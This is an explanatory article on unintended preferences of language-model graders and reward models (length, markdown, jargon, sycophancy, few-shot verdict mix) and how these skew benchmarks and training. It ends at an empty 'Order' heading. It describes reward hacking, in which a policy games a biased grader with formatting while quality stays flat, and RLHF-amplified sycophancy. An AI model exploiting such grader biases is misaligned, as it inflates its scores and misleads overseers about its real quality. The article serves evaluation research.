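# Unintended preferences of language-model graders and their effect on benchmarks and training

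## How a language model grades, and what counts as an unintended preference

A model grader is a language model that scores or compares answers, usually answers that other language models wrote. Researchers also call it an "LLM-as-a-judge", an "autograder" or a "model-based scorer". On a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, developers use the grader's verdicts to rank the models. In training, they use its scores as the reward, the number that a model learns to increase. In both uses, the grader may have an unintended preference, which is a consistent tendency to favour something that nobody asked it to favour, such as bullet points, length, or the answers of a related model.

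### Why models took over the grading

A program can mark a multiple-choice question by comparing one letter with a key, and it can mark computer code by running tests. An essay or a piece of medical advice has no key, because many different texts would be good answers. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the word sequences that an answer shares with a reference text. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) called these metrics ineffective for open-ended questions, which mostly have no reference text. They also noted that the closed-ended benchmarks of the time barely distinguished a chat assistant from the raw model it was built on, although users strongly preferred the assistant.

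People can judge open-ended answers, but this is slow and expensive. For MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, Zheng and colleagues recruited 58 labelers, mostly graduate students, and collected about 3,000 votes on the answers of six models. Every new model would need fresh votes. They proposed replacing the labelers with GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, which could grade at any scale and wrote out a reason for each verdict. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) describes the change as moving the cost of grading from humans to models, since the standard method still requires a call to a top model for every grade.

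### Four formats

A grader is an ordinary language model whose prompt contains an instruction, the question and one or more answers. A program then reads the verdict from the model's output. Four grading formats are common, and benchmarks often combine them.

In **pairwise comparison**, the grader receives a question and two answers, and returns the better one or a tie. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) chose this format for a website where the public votes on models, because they saw no way to hold so many strangers to one scoring scale. Its drawback is that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models: 10 models make 45 pairs, and 100 make 4,950. GDPval-AA, a benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations, currently uses this format. According to the *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models,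 the grader sees the task, its files and two anonymous submissions, labelled A and B at random. For each comparison, the company draws one grader from a panel of three: GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.

For a **single score**, the grader receives one answer and returns a number, say from 1 to 10. This takes one call per answer, however many models compete. Zheng and colleagues warned that such scores may miss small differences between two answers and are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts when someone uses a different grader. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) add in *Justice or Prejudice?* that a grader with no reference answer has little to base an absolute score on, so incidental context can easily change it.

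A **rubric** splits the judgment into written criteria. The grader receives the answer with the whole list, or with one criterion at a time, and returns a verdict on each. A program then adds up the verdicts, often with weights. For GDP.pdf, a benchmark of questions about long professional documents, experts wrote 1,275 criteria for 100 tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna judges each criterion in a separate call, without seeing the source document or the name of the model that answered. An attempt counts toward the headline score only if it meets every criterion. When Artificial Analysis (2026) added the benchmark to its index in September, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, met every criterion on 33.2% of attempts.

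With a **reference answer**, the grader is also given an official or expert answer and checks whether the new one matches, so it only has to recognise a correct answer rather than work it out. HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 very hard exam questions, is graded this way. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* uses "rubric" for the official answer and the criteria together. In its experiments, removing the criteria but keeping the official answer made no measurable difference, which suggests that the rubric's effect comes mostly from the answer.

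### From verdicts to rankings and rewards

A pile of pairwise verdicts still has to become a ranking. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo and its formal treatment by Bradley and Terry in 1952. It gives each competitor one number, its strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

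P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Equal strengths give each side a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of 1 gives the stronger side a 73% chance. Software searches for the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable. Only differences between strengths matter, so a leaderboard has to set one point on the scale by hand. GDPval-AA fits a variant of the formula with an extra term for each judge's quality. It sets the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600 on the Elo scale used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning.

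The formula assumes that one consistent order exists. If a grader prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of strengths can reproduce its verdicts. The formula also ignores why an answer won, so an answer that wins because of its bullet points counts as much as one that wins on substance. The same problem arises in sport, where part of a team's record comes from playing at home, and Fang and colleagues describe extensions that add a separate term for such advantages.

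A reward model is a grader that applies the same formula to answers instead of competitors. It takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, the reward. Developers train it on human or AI preferences until the difference between two answers' rewards predicts which answer the raters chose. They then use the reward to train a second model, the policy. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable, usually with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. A language model with a rubric can also supply the reward, without a separate reward model.

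### Quality, preference and noise

The central notion fits in one line:

score = quality + preference terms + noise

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) write a grader's score as the sum of a "gold" reward, a joint bias term and evaluation noise. The gold reward is the quality that the score should measure. The bias term covers the grader's unintended preferences, which are the amounts it adds or subtracts for features that should not count. The noise varies from one run to the next and averages out.

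Suppose two answers both deserve a 6, but one has bullet points and the grader adds half a point for them. Noise also moves each score by up to a point either way. In a single comparison, the noise can easily hide the half point. Over a thousand such comparisons, the noise averages out towards zero and the half point remains.

The equation is a simplification. Nobody observes quality directly, so the best available substitute is a gold label, which comes from experts, a test suite or an exact answer. The preferences may also interact, which is why Wang, Hao and colleagues write a single joint term instead of separate ones. Raw scores are not enough to identify the preference terms. Answers with bullet points, for example, may score higher because they are better on average.

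Hence the counterfactual definition: change one feature, hold the rest fixed, and see how far the score moves. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, put it as follows for a reward model R and a feature F:

preference for F = average of [ R(prompt, answer with F) − R(prompt, answer without F) ]

The average covers many prompts and such counterfactual pairs. For a grader that only compares responses, the equivalent measure is the share of pairs in which the version with the feature wins, counting a tie as half a win. A share of 50% means the grader is indifferent to the feature.

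When the two definitions are combined, the noise cancels in the average, leaving the change in the preference terms plus any change in quality. The measurement therefore isolates a preference only if the edit did not change quality. This is hard to ensure, because a model that rewrites prose as a list may also drop a qualification or add a heading. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy asked for minimal edits and used rewriting models from three providers, so that one rewriter's habits could not produce the whole effect. They also counted a feature as a bias only if the reward model favored it while a stronger language model, standing in for human judgment, preferred the answer without it. This second test guards against calling a real improvement a bias, but it misses any preference that the stronger model shares and any preference for a feature to which the stronger model is indifferent.

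One of their measurements shows how much the prompts matter. With Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, lists raised scores by only 0.02 points (with a margin of 0.14) on a broad mixture of prompts, but by 2.30 points on requests for how-to guides. The second preference may be intended, since step-by-step instructions often read better as a list. That depends on what the designers wanted, which the measurement can't establish.

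Ye and colleagues use a simpler criterion. They alter an answer without changing its correctness, for instance by adding a made-up citation, and treat any change in the verdict as a sign of bias. A changed verdict on a single item is not enough to show a preference, because a noisy grader may change its verdict on an identical prompt. To show a preference, the verdicts must shift in a consistent direction over many items.

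### Faults that resemble a preference

Random inconsistency is the noise term, and it can be small in current graders. *Rubricon* (2026) found that eight repeated runs of GPT-5 mini agreed on 97.2% of rubric criteria. High agreement is weak evidence about preferences, though, because a grader that always rewards bullet points is perfectly repeatable.

Uniform leniency or strictness shifts all scores by the same amount. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, estimates this shift separately from favouritism, with one coefficient for how high a grader scores overall and others for how it treats each model. A uniform shift cancels in pairwise comparisons and does not change a ranking by average score, provided the same grader marks every model. Artificial Analysis ensures this in another benchmark, AA-Briefcase, by always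 giving a particular rubric check to the same grader. The shift still changes the scores themselves, especially when an answer must meet every criterion to pass. GDP.pdf has about 13 criteria per task, so a grader that wrongly failed 3% of criteria, independently of each other, would pass a flawless answer only about 67% of the time.

A grader's lack of knowledge is harder to distinguish from a preference. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, in both orders, and in 14 of 20 cases it accepted a wrong answer as correct. Asking it to solve the problem first cut the failures to 6, and showing it a reference answer it had generated beforehand cut them to 3. In one example, GPT-4 could solve the problem when asked separately, but the answers it was grading misled it. Errors like these are noise if they favor no particular kind of answer. But if a grader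 that cannot check the mathematics relies on a confident tone instead, its lack of knowledge works as a preference.

Then there are preferences that the designers did want. A rubric that asks for citations should raise the score of an answer with citations.

Length can fall under any of these headings. If longer answers score higher in a sample of ten, that may be luck. If all the competing models write at about the same length, a bonus for length raises all their scores about equally and amounts to leniency. A grader that can't follow a proof may mistake a long one for a careful one. Longer answers may also cover more of what the question asked, which is quality. The designers may also have decided how length should count, as when Artificial Analysis reports a length-adjusted score for HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. An unintended preference for length is the part of the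 effect that none of these explains.

### Why an agreement rate is not enough

The usual evidence that a grader works is how often it agrees with people. The best-known figure, "over 80%", comes from MT-Bench and is now dated. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human labelers on 85% of votes, while labelers agreed with each other on 81%. With ties included, and with verdicts that changed with the order of the answers counted as ties, the rates were 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for guessing. Agreement was about 70% for closely matched models, where a leaderboard most depends on its grader, and nearly 100% when one model was much stronger.

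Recent figures are similar. For *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether coding agents can act like staff engineers, three model graders each agreed with a reference engineer on 85–86% of rubric criteria, and a second engineer agreed on 85%. Some of this agreement may come from the procedure, since both engineers saw the graders' verdict wherever the graders were unanimous. The graders differed more when choosing the better of two attempts. Gemini 4 Argon matched the engineer on 14 of 15 pairs, Claude Fable 5.1 on 13 and GPT-6 Astra on 9. Fifteen pairs is a small sample, but it shows that graders can agree with an engineer almost equally often on individual criteria and still differ in their verdicts on whole answers.

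An invented example shows why. Two models answer 100 questions, one in prose and one in bullet points. People prefer the prose answer on 60 questions and the bulleted answer on 40. Two graders each agree with people on 80 of the 100 pairs. The first grader errs at random, so on average it picks bullets on 12 pairs where people preferred prose, and prose on 8 pairs where they preferred bullets. The second grader makes all 20 of its errors by picking bullets where people preferred prose.

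| Who judges | Agreement with people | Wins for prose | Wins for bullets | Lead of the prose model, in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 60 | 40 | +70 |
| Grader with random errors | 80% | 56 | 44 | +42 |
| Grader with errors favouring bullets | 80% | 40 | 60 | −70 |

The first grader understates the gap but gets the order right, while the second reverses the order. Adding more questions would only make the second grader's result settle more firmly on the wrong winner. Cohen's kappa, the standard correction for chance agreement, is 0.59 for the first grader and 0.62 for the second, so it makes the more harmful grader look slightly better.

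The difference is even larger in training. A policy that turns its prose into bullet points and changes nothing else gains nothing on average under the first grader. Under the second, it wins comparisons it used to lose, and the algorithm reinforces the use of bullet points. The reward goes up while quality stays the same, which is the start of reward hacking.

Low agreement can also be misleading. In a simulated example, Dubois and colleagues obtained an agreement coefficient below zero, which makes the grader look useless. Agreement rose substantially after they subtracted each grader's overall leniency or strictness. Most of the disagreement had been a constant offset between human and model graders, which does not change which model comes first.

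## Where the preferences come from

Developers build a grader in stages, and unintended preferences can enter at each one. They start with a language model pretrained on a large body of text, and they may train it further on preference data. If the grader works from written instructions, someone also writes its prompt.

### Pretraining

A reward model usually starts as a language model that has already been trained. Developers replace the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a reward, and the rest of the network starts preference training with what it learned in pretraining. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether this earlier learning affects the reward model's scores.

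They used exhaustive token search, which largely the same team, Christian, Kirk and colleagues, had introduced in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025). A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes, typically a word or part of one. The researchers ask a question that one token can answer, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and have the reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the reply. That takes about 256,000 scores for a reward model built on Google's Gemma 2 and about 128,000 for one built on Meta's Llama 3. Because the search covers every token, it is certain to find the highest-scoring one-token answer, but it can only be used for very short answers.

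The 2025 search included two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preferences. The one based on Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while the one based on Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest. To test whether this difference held more widely, the 2026 study gave 54 versions of the question to each of ten leading open reward models, four based on Gemma and six on Llama. Half the versions asked for the best thing and half for the worst, with small changes of wording. The study then sorted the words using a dictionary psychologists had compiled for two broad kinds of value. Agency words, such as "freedom" and "success", concern a person's own goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "family", concern relationships.

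When the question asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When the question asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed, which suggests that the models were not simply scoring certain words higher regardless of the question. The effect size (Cohen's d) was 0.40 to 0.43, so the two families' average ranks were about 0.4 standard deviations apart. If the ranks were normally distributed, a random rank from the family that favoured the words would be higher than a random rank from the other family about 61% of the time.

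The Llama-based models favored agency words only relative to the Gemma-based models, and still put more communion words at the top. Among their ten highest-scoring tokens, the Llama-based models had on average 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, while the Gemma-based models had 5 and none. The results for a second dictionary, of moral terms, were also less clear. Gemma-based models ranked words of loyalty and sanctity higher than Llama-based models did for both the best and the worst thing, which looks more like a tendency to score those words highly in general than a difference in values.

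To find the source of the difference, Christian and colleagues put the same questions to the base models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. These models don't produce rewards, but they assign a probability to each possible next word, so the researchers ranked 82 nouns by log probability. The split between agency and communion was already present in both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions.

A second comparison treats the gap between two language models as if it were itself a reward. In theory, training on a reward produces a model with

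P_tuned(answer) = P_base(answer) × e^(β × reward) / Z

where β sets how hard training pushes towards the reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

reward = (1/β) × log [ P_tuned(answer) / P_base(answer) ] + constant

For any two models, even if neither was derived from the other, the second line gives the reward that would turn the first model into the second. The ratio is erratic for junk tokens that neither model would write, so the researchers multiplied its logarithm by the token's average probability under the two models. As a check, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words related to authority, and the measure ranked all ten highest.

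Going from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B, the highest-scoring token was "Freedom", and the two lowest were "Love" and the double asterisk that opens bold text. These two base models therefore differ in a formatting habit at least as much as in a value. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion parameters) with Gemma 2 models (2 to 27 billion), and the gap mostly grew with model size.

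To test whether preference training could remove the difference, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical data and settings. When they used about 77,000 preference pairs from Skywork, a widely used open collection, the gap was widest at the start. It narrowed as the Gemma-based model came to score "choice" higher and the Llama-based model came to score "families" higher. The ranks settled about a third of the way through training, but a gap remained. In further runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a different collection, the source of the data mattered little and the amount mattered more. It took roughly 100,000 pairs to overcome the difference.

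That figure does not hold for every reward model. One based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and it still differed from both of the others after 100,000 pairs. Published Gemma- and Llama-based reward models from another team still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. That team had added a penalty to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its preferences, but nobody has tested this separately. However, the controlled runs used small models and a form of finetuning that adjusts relatively few parameters, so heavier training might erase more of the base model's preferences.

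These results show that two graders trained on the same preference data can score the same answers differently because they have different base models, which developers tend to choose for performance. They don't show which family is wrong, because there is no gold label for the greatest thing ever. The size of the effect is open to dispute. In the 2025 data, the base model alone accounted for 27% of the variation in how similarly two reward models ranked tokens, but a model's rank on RewardBench, a public accuracy benchmark for reward models, explained far more. In a regression with both, the coefficient was 0.69 for benchmark rank and 0.05 for the base model.

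Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, offer independent support from models that answer questions instead of grading. They finetuned two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, and measured 32 cognitive biases, such as choosing a treatment with a 90% survival rate over one with a 10% mortality rate. Models with the same pretrained base had more similar biases than models with the same finetuning data.

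Pretraining may also leave graders with a preference for familiar text. In the 2025 search, common English words tended to score higher than rare ones. After the researchers controlled for how positive each word was, the effect remained in eight of the ten models when the question asked for the worst thing, but in only two when it asked for the best. Because word frequency is irrelevant to a reward model's task, Christian and colleagues suspected that the effect came from the base model, which was originally trained to predict likely words. Familiarity is also one proposed cause of self-preference, a grader's tendency to favour its own answers.

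### Preference data

The next source is the comparisons themselves. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy (undue agreement with the user) and vagueness. It tested four reward models, all trained on the Skywork collection, and three general models used as graders (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all since superseded).

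The researchers built 100 counterfactual pairs for each feature. A language model first rewrote an answer to add the feature, for example by changing "healthy blood pressure" to "hemodynamic homeostasis", and then rewrote the result to remove it. Each pair consisted of these two rewrites, so that any traces of rewriting would appear in both. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because these required expert knowledge.

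On average, the graders' verdicts conflicted with the human majority in about 39% of pairs, but the results varied widely by feature. Reward models chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7%. Reward models chose the list in 89.5% of pairs, but this high rate doesn't indicate a bias relative to people, who chose it about as often. People disliked jargon, choosing it in only 20.9% of pairs, while reward models were nearly indifferent, choosing it in 47.5%. Reward models chose the sycophantic version about as often as people did, or slightly less, but general models chose it in roughly 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

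When edits isolated the five features, people mildly disliked them, while a strong reward model moderately favoured them. Averaged over the features, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with the human verdict and at +0.36 with the reward model's.

To find out where the reward model could have learned to prefer lists and jargon, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs of its training data. When only one answer in a pair was a list, the label favoured it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, the label favoured it 54.4% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula shows how a reward model can come to over-use such weak cues. If it had no other information about the answers, it would fit these rates by giving lists a bonus of ln(0.655/0.345), or about 0.64, and jargon a bonus of about 0.18. Such a bonus rarely matters when one answer is right and the other wrong. But when two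 answers are otherwise equally good, the bonus is the only difference between their scores, so a grader that picks the higher score picks the jargon every time, even though the labels favoured it only 54.4% of the time.

Real training pairs also combine features. An expert's answer may contain both jargon and better information, and the label records only which answer was preferred, not why. The reward model can therefore learn to favor the jargon. People who see jargon added to an otherwise unchanged answer can judge the jargon separately, which may be why they rejected it so often.

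Most of the training labels came from models, although Bharadwaj and colleagues describe them as human. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the collection, reports that humans labelled 13,930 of the 81,973 pairs in the first release, or 17%. GPT-4 labelled another 8,504, and ArmoRM, a reward model built on Llama 3, labelled the remaining 59,539. ArmoRM's preferences could therefore pass into every reward model trained on the collection, including the Gemma-based ones. Liu and colleagues noticed that ArmoRM often gave higher scores to answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama than to answers from 70-billion-parameter ones. They suspected a rating bias and subtracted 0.1 from all the small model's scores before selecting the data. Other preferences would not have stood out like this, because nobody knew what scores to expect.

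Labels that designers want can also have side effects. In the 2025 token search, Christian and colleagues compared reward models' rankings of more than 7,000 people, things and concepts with rankings by volunteers on a website. The volunteers ranked "Black people" about 200th, while the models ranked the term about 6,600th on average. Training for harmlessness is one possible explanation. If hateful answers are rated lower and often name particular groups, a reward model may learn to give lower scores to the names themselves. The volunteers were not a representative sample, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

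In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training on a reward model, a sycophantic bias in the labels can become a bias in the reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this formally by comparing answers that agree with a user's false belief to answers that correct it. For an idealised reward model with unlimited data, the paper proves that agreement earns more reward on average exactly when the average log-odds of labellers choosing it are above zero.

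Log-odds give great weight to near-unanimous verdicts, so a simple majority of votes may not show which answers a reward model will favour. Suppose that labellers choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and only 1% of the time in the tenth. Agreement wins 54% of all votes, but its average log-odds are (9 × 0.41 − 4.60) / 10, or about −0.09, so the reward model favours correction. For the same reason, the raw win rate of 54.4% for jargon in the training data does not determine whether the reward model will favour jargon.

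Shapira and colleagues then measured the preference for agreement in public reward models, using 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user for each question. Agreement earned the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Correction scored higher on most questions, so it would be too strong to say that reward models prefer flattery in general. Labellers may favour agreement because they find it more supportive or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes are an important cause, asking people to label answers to their own prompts should produce more sycophantic graders, but this conjecture remains untested.

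If the data can teach a preference, more data might unteach it. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the losing answer, and trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature. The method, counterfactual data augmentation, cut the average conflict with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. The results by feature are less even (changes in percentage points):

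| Feature | Change in how often the version with the feature wins | Change in conflict with people | 95% interval for the change in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |

Only vagueness and jargon show a clear gain in agreement with people. The fix probably overcorrected for structure and sycophancy, which the reward models had favoured no more than people did. In every added pair, the rejected response has the feature, so training lowers the feature's value wherever it started, and nothing in the pairs indicates where to stop. The experiment shows that preference data can change these preferences, but it does not prove that imbalances in the original data caused them. Proving that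 would require a reward model trained on balanced data from the start.

### The grading prompt

A grading prompt often includes a few worked examples with verdicts. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, tested whether the mix of verdicts in those examples affects the grading. Their grader, Llama 3.1 8B, compared each answer to a question about a video with a reference answer and returned yes or no. The researchers varied how many of the prompt's four examples had a yes verdict, and kept the same 200 answers from each of two benchmarks, NExT-QA and MSVD-QA. Two people also judged every answer, and Claude Opus 4.7 broke ties.

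| Verdicts in the examples | Answers accepted, NExT-QA | Answers accepted, MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 yes, 3 no | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| 2 yes, 2 no (first set) | 55.5% | 61.5% |
| 2 yes, 2 no (second set) | 55.0% | 66.0% |
| 3 yes, 1 no | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human consensus | 56.5% | 63.5% |

Examples labeled mostly "yes" pushed the grader's acceptance rate 29.5 and 19.5 points above the human consensus, while examples labeled mostly "no" had almost no effect. On NExT-QA, the grader with mostly "yes" examples accepted 66 of the 87 answers that people had rejected, compared with 33 and 40 for the balanced sets. This bias can raise a weak model's score more than a strong one's, because a weak model gives more bad answers that the grader might accept.

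Ahmad and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the grader returning whichever of "yes" and "no" has the higher probability. Examples that say yes raise the probability of "yes". If the grader already tends to answer "yes", this increase makes it accept many more borderline answers, whereas examples that say no must first offset that tendency. The researchers did not record the probabilities needed to test this explanation, and their table gives it little support, because with balanced examples the grader accepted slightly fewer answers than people did in three of four cases.

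The finding also rests on only one small grader and two sets of examples, one mostly yes and one mostly no. The mostly-yes set also had a different mix of question types. Tests with a single example showed an effect in the same direction, as a yes example gave scores 5 to 7 points higher than a no example, but in those tests the example could also have changed the answers themselves. It is not known whether scores from 1 to 10 or pairwise verdicts shift in the same way.

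People who write a grading prompt tend to illustrate it with good answers, so most of their examples have a "yes" verdict, which may bias the grader toward "yes". Including as many "no" examples as "yes" examples takes no extra effort, but it does not make the grader reliable. Even with balanced examples, agreement with people on individual answers was only fair.

### Why designers do not foresee them

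Nobody writes these preferences down. A rubric's author can list what should count, but not everything that shouldn't. For example, OpenAI had no reason to forbid a bonus for words about creatures until one of its training rewards turned out to give one. Preference data don't state these preferences either, because a vote records a choice but not the reason for it. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* that even the voter may not know the reason.

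A statistical analysis of 12,249 comparisons of scientific answers with citations, judged by people and four open models, suggests some reasons for the judges' choices. An answer that spread its citations over more sources (by one standard deviation) was 1.8 percentage points more likely to win with people and 5.2 to 7.5 points more likely with the models, although the models could not open any of the sources. Answers with more citations were 3.5 points less likely to win with people and 12.8 points less likely with Skywork-Critic, a model trained specifically to grade, but there was no clear association for Gemma or Qwen. Gemma and Qwen strongly favoured longer answers, while people and Skywork-Critic did not. These are correlations in existing answers, not the results of controlled edits. All four models used the same prompt, so its author could not have predicted the differences between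 them by rereading it.

Average accuracy, like an agreement rate, doesn't reveal a grader's unintended preferences, because it counts errors without showing which kinds of answers they favor. After counterfactual training by Bharadwaj and colleagues, reward models chose vague answers almost 30 points less often, but their average score on RewardBench barely changed. If a benchmark's labels are biased in the same direction as the grader, the grader's biased choices are scored as correct.

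Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested graders for biases that ordinary accuracy tests miss. They added an irrelevant feature, such as a citation to an authority or a more confident tone, to pairs of answers with known human preferences. They counted a failure as bias only if the grader had judged the original pair correctly, which excluded errors caused by ignorance. Across 18 graders, they found significant biases of many kinds.

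## Preferences for length, format, order and irrelevant context

People most often suspect model graders of favouring long answers, formatted answers and whichever answer comes first. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured all three preferences in five graders (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B). It used 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, 200 from LLMBar, a benchmark that pairs a good answer with a worse one that looks appealing, and 375 purpose-built pairs, most of which an unbiased grader should call a tie. It also compared nine ways of reducing bias. The tests ran from April to June 2025, and newer models have since replaced all five graders.

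Soumik's bias score is the share of pairs in which the grader picks the version with the feature, minus the share in which it picks the other version. A score of 0 means no preference, and +1 means the grader always picks the version with the feature. If there are no ties, +0.76 means it picks that version in 88 of 100 pairs.

| Grader | Score for markdown over prose | Score for longer over shorter | Markdown chosen on 30 pairs that people also judged |
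|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 53% |
| Two people | – | – | 57% |

### Format

Each format pair had the same content in plain prose and in markdown, which produces headings, bullet points and bold text. Each grader judged all 50 pairs in both orders, so a preference for one position could not be mistaken for a preference for markdown. Format had the largest effect of the three features in four of the five graders, although for Llama its effect was about the same as that of length.

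To check whether people also prefer markdown, Soumik and one volunteer judged 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time, with a margin of about 13 points, and agreed with each other on only 53% of pairs. This is enough to say that the Gemini models and Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown more often than these two readers did, but two readers are a weak basis for comparison. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' counterfactual pairs, people chose the more structured version about as often as reward models did.

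The preference for markdown also varied by subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 picked markdown every time on mathematics questions (+1.00), but scored only +0.25 and 0.00 respectively on creative writing, where GPT-4o favoured prose (−0.45). Each of these figures rests on 20 comparisons. A single figure for a grader's format bias therefore depends heavily on the mix of questions. Designers may endorse part of the preference, since headings and code blocks help readers follow a technical answer.

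### Length

For the length pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash followed instructions to elaborate on short answers without adding facts, expanding them from about 64 words to about 178. Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly favoured the longer version. With only 50 pairs, a score can be off by up to 0.28, so Claude Sonnet 4's −0.12 may not reflect a preference. The gap between Claude's and Llama's scores is too large for this error to explain.

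A grader that picks the shorter version might be penalising padding, or it might simply prefer short text. To test this, Soumik took 25 thorough answers of about 485 words and cut each one off at a sentence boundary after about 40% of its length. The full answers were more complete, and all five graders picked them in 88–100% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4 therefore did not simply prefer short answers. But the control can't rule out a simple preference for long answers in Llama or the Gemini models, because a grader that always picked the longer answer would also pass it.

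The direction of a length preference is easy to get wrong. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the answer meant to be longer was shorter than the original. Soumik's final analysis scores each verdict by which answer was longer. However, one passage of the paper, apparently left over from an earlier analysis, still reports that all five graders preferred shorter answers.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), a larger study, seems to contradict the positive scores. It tested 21 graders from nine providers, including models released in spring 2026. On MT-Bench, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every grader, and 0.001 for Llama 3.3 70B. But this correlation comes from existing answers, which differ in quality as well as length, so a difference in quality could mask a preference for length. Soumik's pairs come closer to the counterfactual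 definition. Norman and colleagues also used only one grading prompt, and they warn against reading their result as proof that length bias has gone.

The direction of the preference can vary widely between reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Each problem had a wrong solution of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171 words, and a padded version of the correct one averaging 477 words. The table gives the share of problems on which each reward model scored the correct solution above the wrong one.

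| Reward model | Correct solution, normal length | Correct solution, padded |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (the oldest) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

The old DeBERTa model could not tell correct solutions from wrong ones at normal length, but it usually picked the correct solution once that solution was much longer. The four newer models became less accurate when the correct solution was longer, and AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred the wrong solution on 44% of problems when the correct one was padded. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had curated to remove the old preference for length, which seems to have overcorrected it. The padding itself may explain some of the drop, because a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote it and may have muddled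 some solutions.

On RewardBench 2, a broad benchmark, these newer models still tended to give longer answers higher rewards. The rank correlation between length and reward was 0.27 for Skywork-Llama-8B and 0.37 for AllenAI-Llama-8B. Taken alone, these correlations would suggest that both models favor long answers.

It is therefore no longer safe to say that graders in general like long answers. Whether they prefer a longer answer depends on the grader, the kind of answer, and whether the extra words add anything.

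### Order

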